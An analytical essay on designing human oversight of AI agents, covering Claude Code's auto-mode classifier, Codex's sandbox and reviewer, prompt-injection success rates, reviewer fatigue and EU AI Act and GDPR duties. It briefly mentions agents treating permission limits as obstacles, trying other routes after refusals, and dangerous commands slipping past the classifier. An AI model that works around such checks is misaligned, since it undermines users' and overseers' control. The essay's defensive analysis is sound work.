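Auto mode started as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans, according to an update to the August announcement. By late November, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, although organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

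The resulting design combines standardised and adjustable parts:

| Part of the design | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared default | New sessions start in auto mode | Users and administrators |
| Fixed rules | How the classifier works out what a command does and whether the user authorised it | Anthropic |
| Project settings | Permission rules stored with the code for the whole team | The project's developers |
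| Personal settings | Starting mode, allow, ask and deny rules, and the services the classifier should trust | Each user |
| Administrators' locks | Turning auto mode or bypass mode off, or fixing the default for the organisation | Administrators |

Users have more freedom to tighten the system's restrictions than to loosen them. Deny rules block an action in every mode, and ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode. Narrow allow rules also work in auto mode, but the software suspends any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. The suspension ends when the user leaves auto mode.

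Personal trust settings are useful because they supply facts that the classifier cannot determine itself. By default, the classifier treats only the current project as trusted, so it may block a routine upload to a company's own server. Anthropic lets an organisation list its trusted code repositories, storage and web domains. Such facts are a better reason for settings to differ between users than how much each user dislikes prompts.

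Users can still switch to bypass mode unless an administrator has disabled it. Anthropic may ask people who have chosen another starting mode to switch to auto mode, but they can decline. The new default therefore mainly protects people who never changed their settings. The quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode may be the ones that most need protection, but if their users don't agree to switch, only an administrator can protect them, by disabling bypass mode.

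Auto mode also changes what happens after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one person refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and did not know whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the software instructs the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

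Users also lose some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined published proposals and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users could not always control those guardrails. Claude Code's trust settings and personal rules partly address this problem, but users cannot edit some of the classifier's instructions.

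### Codex and the case for limiting access

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar division between personal and organisational settings but a different starting point. In mid-2026, OpenAI described two layers of control. A sandbox restricts the files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. A common policy lets it work freely inside the sandbox and ask only when it needs to go outside.

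Anthropic had made automated review the default by August, while in OpenAI's documentation from May the user was the default reviewer and a separate AI reviewer was optional. One reason OpenAI gives for using a separate agent is that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a permission limit as another obstacle.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which return at the next start. Exceptions to managed defaults are therefore temporary, whereas a Claude Code user who impatiently turns off prompts for a command creates a rule that lasts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, individual Codex users can also write their own policy for the AI reviewer, but the organisation's requirements take precedence.

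In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs compared the two products on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review.

That gap is probably due more to the models than to the automated checks. Anthropic's models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even in bypass mode, so auto mode had little left to stop. The effect of automated review is easier to see in Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate on the same model from 19.03% to 5.83%.

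In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people for approval every few steps will not keep them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He doubts that any automated check could catch an ordinary-looking instruction to run a helper program that turns out to steal data.

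His preferred solution is to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protects careful and careless users equally, even when the classifier makes a mistake. However, Anthropic's engineering article describes the company's own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and some tasks need the network access that the sandbox removes. An organisation can reasonably use both a sandbox and a classifier, so that the sandbox limits the damage from anything the classifier misses.

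### Predicting when a user will step in

A more individualised agent would learn each person's style of supervision and ask for help only when that person would want to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that carry out tasks on websites in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, with an agent they could pause or take over from at any time.

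The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | When the person intervenes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent usually finishes the task |
| Takeover | Seldom and usually late | The person tends to keep control |
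| Hands-on | Often and fairly late | The person and the agent alternate |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier | The person gives control back |

The algorithm produces as many groups as the researchers request, so getting four groups does not prove that there are four natural types. The 20 participants average five per group. The styles usefully describe how people shared control in this study, but another sample might divide differently.

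Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. They left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. The best model was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. Always predicting no intervention was equally accurate, because people seldom intervened.

Unlike the program that always predicts "no", the model found some interventions. Its accuracy and F1 score, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, imply that it correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and predicted 8 that did not happen. An agent that relied on it would have asked at about a fifth of the right moments, and half its questions would have been unnecessary. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is a gain in percentage points over untrained versions of the same models, which were right on fewer than a quarter of steps.

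Training a separate model for each style helped in two of the three groups. For takeover users, the model trained on hands-on users worked better than their own, probably because their own was trained on only 11 interventions. The test also used the same people as the training, so the method may work less well for new users.

In a follow-up, 16 people used an agent that asked for help when the model predicted they would intervene. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. But 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, and nobody tried the new one with a common model instead of the style-specific ones. The higher ratings may show that people like being asked at better moments, but they cannot show that tailoring by style was the reason or that users caught more errors.

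Predicting when a user will intervene is different from knowing when they should. An agent that predicted interventions perfectly, and asked for permission only when it expected one, would never ask a completely hands-off user, even before a disastrous purchase. A user's intervention style is a reasonable basis for deciding when to ask about matters of taste, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, because the user's wishes define the right answer. For irreversible actions, the decision to ask should depend on the action rather than the user's style.

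### Keeping reviewers able to review

Automated checks leave people with fewer decisions, but the remaining ones may be the hardest. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI agents wears down the attention and skill that such review requires.

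They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as evidence that an agent did well, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals can produce agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to question.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for lasting harm is less direct than the slogan suggests. That evidence comes partly from users' own reports and from early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays using AI. The fall in the testers' catch rate supports the claim that reviewers tire within a session, but it doesn't show whether developers lose skill over months.

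Mitchell and colleagues recommend several changes that do not require a profile of each user. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. Organisations can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have developers regularly work without AI. They can also separate the reviewer from the person who benefits from approval, although in everyday use of a coding agent these are usually the same person.

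Batching could reduce fatigue by replacing dozens of small decisions with one considered decision, much as a plan does. It is unsuitable for actions that cannot be undone, because the agent must ask about those before it acts. Asking about more actions can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this by simulating a reviewer who tires with each request. The result does not come from a study of people, but the 1,053 testers behaved roughly as the simulation assumes.

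Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers who miss a seeded error take a break, change tasks or be retrained. This responds to how someone is reviewing that day, without labelling them permanently careful or careless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests a similar test, in which reviewers see harmless but incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. If reviewers approve them, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation claims in its policy.

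At the testers' catch rate, 86% of seeded errors would trigger a break, interrupting people too often for them to get much done. An organisation would first have to remove most routine prompts so that people have a fair chance of reading the rest. It would also have to decide who sees the results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance.

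## What the EU AI Act and technical standards require

The EU AI Act contains rules on both human oversight and monitoring workers. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and employers face limits on what they may infer about those people. An employer in the European Union that tests its reviewers with seeded errors and keeps their scores has to follow both sets of rules. The Act does not require an interface to differ between operators. Individualised interfaces are lawful, but one that adapts to data about its operators must meet more rules than a fixed one.

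The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. Software that ranks university applicants falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. An AI tool that reads X-rays is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, one of the regulated products in Annex I. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law. A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

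These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The Act's original bans, including one on inferring workers' emotions, have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities could begin enforcing them in August 2026.

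### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, usually for many customers. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Four provisions concern the people who oversee the system:

| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5) | Provider | Consider the knowledge, experience, education and training to expect of users, and the likely context of use |
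| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do so |
| Article 16(l) | Provider | Meet EU accessibility requirements |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |

The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to enable the people assigned to oversee an AI system to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must do this "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article does not list differences in ability between operators among these factors.

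A workable reading of Article 14 is that the provider designs for the operators it can reasonably expect, and the deployer picks people who fit that description. Reading it as a promise about every person a deployer might assign is harder to sustain, because the provider never meets most of them. Austria's regulator, RTR, divides the work in much the same way. Its *Deployer obligations* makes the provider responsible for the basic oversight tools and the deployer responsible for assigning competent people.

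Article 9(5) serves as a rough design range. It covers what operators know and have learned, but not their eyesight, attention or readiness to trust a machine, and it requires only "due consideration". However, the European Commission's *Article 9* puts the remedies in a useful order. The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally supply information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could fix a confusing transfer of control, like the one on the McCain, through design should therefore not rely on training instead.

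The Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be enabled to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, but people can know about a bias and still have it. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy the wording of the Act without helping anyone catch more errors.

Deployers have wide freedom in how they organise oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They can rotate staff, limit caseloads or give difficult cases to specialists without changing the interface. But they must give operators real authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough.

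A better override button does little for staff whose managers forbid them to use it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes such a case in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted the country's job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

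Under this split, the provider designs the interface without knowing the staff who will use it, and the deployer, who does know them, may be unable to change it. Article 14(3) offers a way round this by letting the provider identify a measure for the deployer to implement. For example, a provider could test a range of alert thresholds and let each deployer choose one from that range. This individualises the interface for each organisation and avoids estimating a setting for each person.

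### When two people must agree

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, Article 14(5) also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If r is the correlation between their mistakes, the share becomes

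0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If the correlation (r) between the two checkers' errors is 0.5, both wrongly confirm 5.5% of false matches, more than five times as many as if their errors were independent. A standardised interface could produce this correlation, for instance by enlarging the matching features of two faces and leaving the differences small. Giving the checkers different views might help, provided that each view is good enough by itself. For such double checks, the EDPS suggests the simpler precaution of having both people judge at the same time without seeing each other's answer.

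### Accessibility

Article 16(l) requires high-risk systems to comply with two EU directives on accessibility for people with disabilities. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, this requirement applies only to systems already covered by EU accessibility law, such as some banking services, e-commerce services and self-service terminals. It therefore does not cover every oversight screen, and may not cover a private insurer's internal review tool.

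Recital 80, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, goes further. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for universal design and "full and equal access" for everyone who uses AI or might be affected by it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, so a provider of an internal tool has good reason to follow Recital 80 but may not be obliged to.

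Employers have a separate duty to individual employees under the EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which requires them to make reasonable accommodation for a disabled employee unless the burden would be disproportionate. If a blind reviewer needs a screen reader, the employer has to consider that need even if other reviewers don't share it. Employers will find this duty much harder to meet if the AI system's provider has ignored assistive technology.

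Hogan Lovells recommends testing against the European standard EN 301 549 and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Among other things, WCAG requires that users can enlarge text to twice its size without losing content, so a warning that disappears when the text grows would fail. It also requires that colour is not the only way of conveying information. Both rules are the same for everyone, but the first requires designers to let users adjust the text size.

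### Emotion, fatigue and attention

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers using such a system as well as selling it, so it also applies to employers who use software bought from another company. It applies to inferences from biometric data, which according to the law firm Freshfields include facial expressions, posture and typing style.

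ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* lists emotions such as anger, sadness and satisfaction, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. For example, it excludes systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

It is unclear which of the two categories attention and boredom belong to. Neither appears in the recital's list, which is only illustrative, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices mention monitoring learners' attention and employees' boredom as uses of emotion recognition. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may take a narrower view. Until a court does so, a provider would be unwise to assume that it can lawfully measure boredom by calling it "low engagement".

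The distinction between emotion and fatigue is hard to apply to facial expressions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the guidelines by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, notes that software can mistake expressions of fatigue for emotions. Half-closed eyes may mean that a reviewer is tired, bored or reading the bottom of the screen. The same uncertainty affects the measurement of drone operators' workload from brain signals, especially if the system is supposed to detect stress.

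The narrow safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), writing about the draft guidelines, adds that a tool for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited.

There is also a statistical reason to be cautious about reading emotions from faces. According to Recital 44 of the EU AI Act, emotional expression varies between cultures and situations and "even within a single individual". Both kinds of variance in the variance rule, between people and within one person, are therefore large. A standard system would misjudge people who express themselves unusually, and a system fitted to one person would need many observations to become reliable.

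### A tool that adjusts reviewers' caseloads

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. Each reviewer checks 60 decisions a day. The bank buys a second AI tool that estimates each reviewer's attention and cuts their caseload to 40 when the estimate falls.

What the tool measures determines whether the bank may use it at all:

| Measurement | Position under the emotion ban |
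|---|---|
| Boredom, inferred from a webcam | Prohibited, since a bank cannot claim a threat to life or health |
| Attention, inferred from eye movements | Unclear, and risky while the Commission's guidelines stand |
| Drowsiness, inferred from closing eyelids | Outside the ban if the tool detects only fatigue |
| Share of seeded errors caught | Outside the ban, because the tool infers no emotion and uses no biometric data |

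The lawful versions of this tool must still meet other rules. Annex III point 4(b) covers AI systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. This tool does both, so it would probably be a high-risk system in its own right and need human oversight itself. As an employer, the bank would have to inform the reviewers and their representatives before using the tool, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

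The tool also has to be accurate enough to justify changing someone's work. For example, it might plant five errors in each shift and cut the next day's caseload if the reviewer catches two or fewer. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors on a good day and 50% on a bad day, the chance of catching two or fewer is about 6% on a good day and 50% on a bad one. If one shift in ten is bad, then over 1,000 shifts the tool would make 50 correct reductions and 52 mistaken ones, and would miss 50 bad shifts.

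Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. A tool that is wrong in about half of its interventions would be hard to justify under any sensible threshold, particularly if reviewers' pay depends on how many cases they finish.

The bank could avoid most of these problems with a rule that is the same for everyone, such as 45 cases a day and a break every hour. A timer that follows a rule written by a person is not an AI system under the Act. A uniform rule would give some reviewers rest they do not need, but it requires no scores and cannot single anyone out by mistake. If the bank still wants to use seeded errors, it could pool the results to decide whether 45 cases a day is the right limit.

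### Data about the operator

Whichever measurement the bank chooses, the scores are personal data, so they fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The bank needs a legal basis for collecting them. Consent is a poor one because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The bank may also use the scores only for purposes compatible with the original one, so a score collected to time someone's breaks should not be used in an annual review. The conditions are likely to be stricter for brain or heart recordings, which can count as health data.

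Systematic monitoring of staff will often require a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned and how to reduce them. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the deployer to use the provider's documentation for this assessment. A provider of an adaptive interface should therefore explain which signals it collects, how long it keeps them and what they change on the screen, since a deployer can assess little from a promise of "intelligent workload balancing" alone.

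Regulators acted on such systems before the AI Act applied. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by analysing the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, and ordered it to stop. The authority required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so an employer can breach the GDPR even when its data fall outside the specially protected categories.

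The EDPS's 2025 guidance addresses how to make oversight work. It explicitly offers no legal interpretation, but it is unusually specific about interfaces. It recommends simple language and visuals, enough time to react, and limits on the information shown at once. It warns that even the colours used to display a decision can lead an operator to accept it too hastily. Almost all of this advice is about improving a single design that all operators share.

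The EDPS addresses individual differences mainly through training, which it wants organisations to tailor to people's expertise, experience and prior knowledge. Its guidance states that no single model of oversight fits every case, but it bases the choice of model on context, task and risk. This is consistent with Article 14 and with the radiology findings, in which the AI's accuracy on a case mattered more than the doctor's background.

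The EDPS also recommends "awareness checkpoints", brief tasks or simulated anomalies that bring an operator's attention back to the system and produce data on how attentive the operator is. As an example, it cites airport X-ray screening, where screeners get immediate personal feedback on threat images inserted into the scans. Such individualised feedback is useful because a screener who keeps missing knives can practise on knives while the screen stays the same for everyone. But if an AI system stores the results and ranks the screeners, it comes close to the performance monitoring listed in Annex III.

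The EDPS proposes that external audits check how much operators rely on the system and whether the interface causes alert fatigue. One audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases. As with Claude Code's approval rate, an auditor would also need to know how often officers followed the tool when it was wrong.

### Standards

The AI Act's wording is too general to build an interface from, so much of the detail will come from standards. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers can comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

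VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes EN 18228, a new standard that turns Article 9 into a structured process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight, logging and transparency. An international project, ISO/IEC 42105, is to give guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Both were still drafts in 2025. Once finished, ISO/IEC 42105 would create a presumption of conformity only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

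ISO 9241-129, the international standard on software individualisation, dates from 2010, more than a decade before current AI systems. It gives guidance on where individualisation may be appropriate or inappropriate and on making individualised features usable and accessible, but leaves the choice of features to the designer. A provider can use the standard to structure a decision about personal settings, but not as proof that a personal alert threshold is safe, because that depends on how operators perform with the threshold.

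### Whether each design could comply

All three designs could satisfy Article 14, but they differ in what the provider would have to show. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, expects tests to range from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but it takes a trial to show whether a tired reviewer notices an error and presses the button in time.

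| Design | Main legal difficulty | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | May exclude some expected operators or people with disabilities | Results for the whole range of expected operators, as well as the average |
| Adjustable | An operator may choose an unsafe setting | Results at the default and the extreme settings, and data on what operators choose |
| Adaptive | Monitoring of workers, and changes that operators may not understand | Accuracy of the measurements, and a comparison with a good fixed design |

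A provider can make the simplest case for a fixed interface. If 29 randomly chosen operators all reach a required catch rate, the provider can be 95% confident that at least 90% of expected operators would reach it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If one fails, the provider needs to test 46 operators in total, with no further failures. Each operator must also review enough seeded errors for their result to be reliable. The Act does not prescribe any of these numbers, and a provider could argue for a lower standard where the risk is small. Where accessibility law applies, the controls and alerts can be fixed, but the text size must be adjustable.

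The provider of an adjustable interface is responsible for every setting it permits. Three settings with four options each make 64 combinations, too many to test with people. The provider can reduce the number of tests by limiting the options and testing the worst combinations, such as the fewest alerts with the smallest warnings. The spell-checker experiment suggests that operators may not choose well. Letting them add alerts but not remove essential ones would make the permitted settings easier to justify.

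An adaptive interface needs the most evidence, because the provider must show that adapting is worth the intrusion. Suppose operators catch 80% of errors with a fixed design and the provider claims 85% for the adaptive one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 900 seeded errors for each design. With 16 errors per operator, that would take 57 people per design if all results were independent. Because some operators are better than others, the trial needs more people. If their catch rates differ by 10 points, as in the earlier example, it needs about 110 per design. Having everyone use both designs, in random order, would reduce this number.

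The provider also has to decide in advance how far the interface may change. Under the Act, a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the requirements. Changes that a learning system makes after release do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and included them in the original assessment. An interface that moves an alert threshold between two tested limits fits this exception much better than one that rearranges itself in untested ways.
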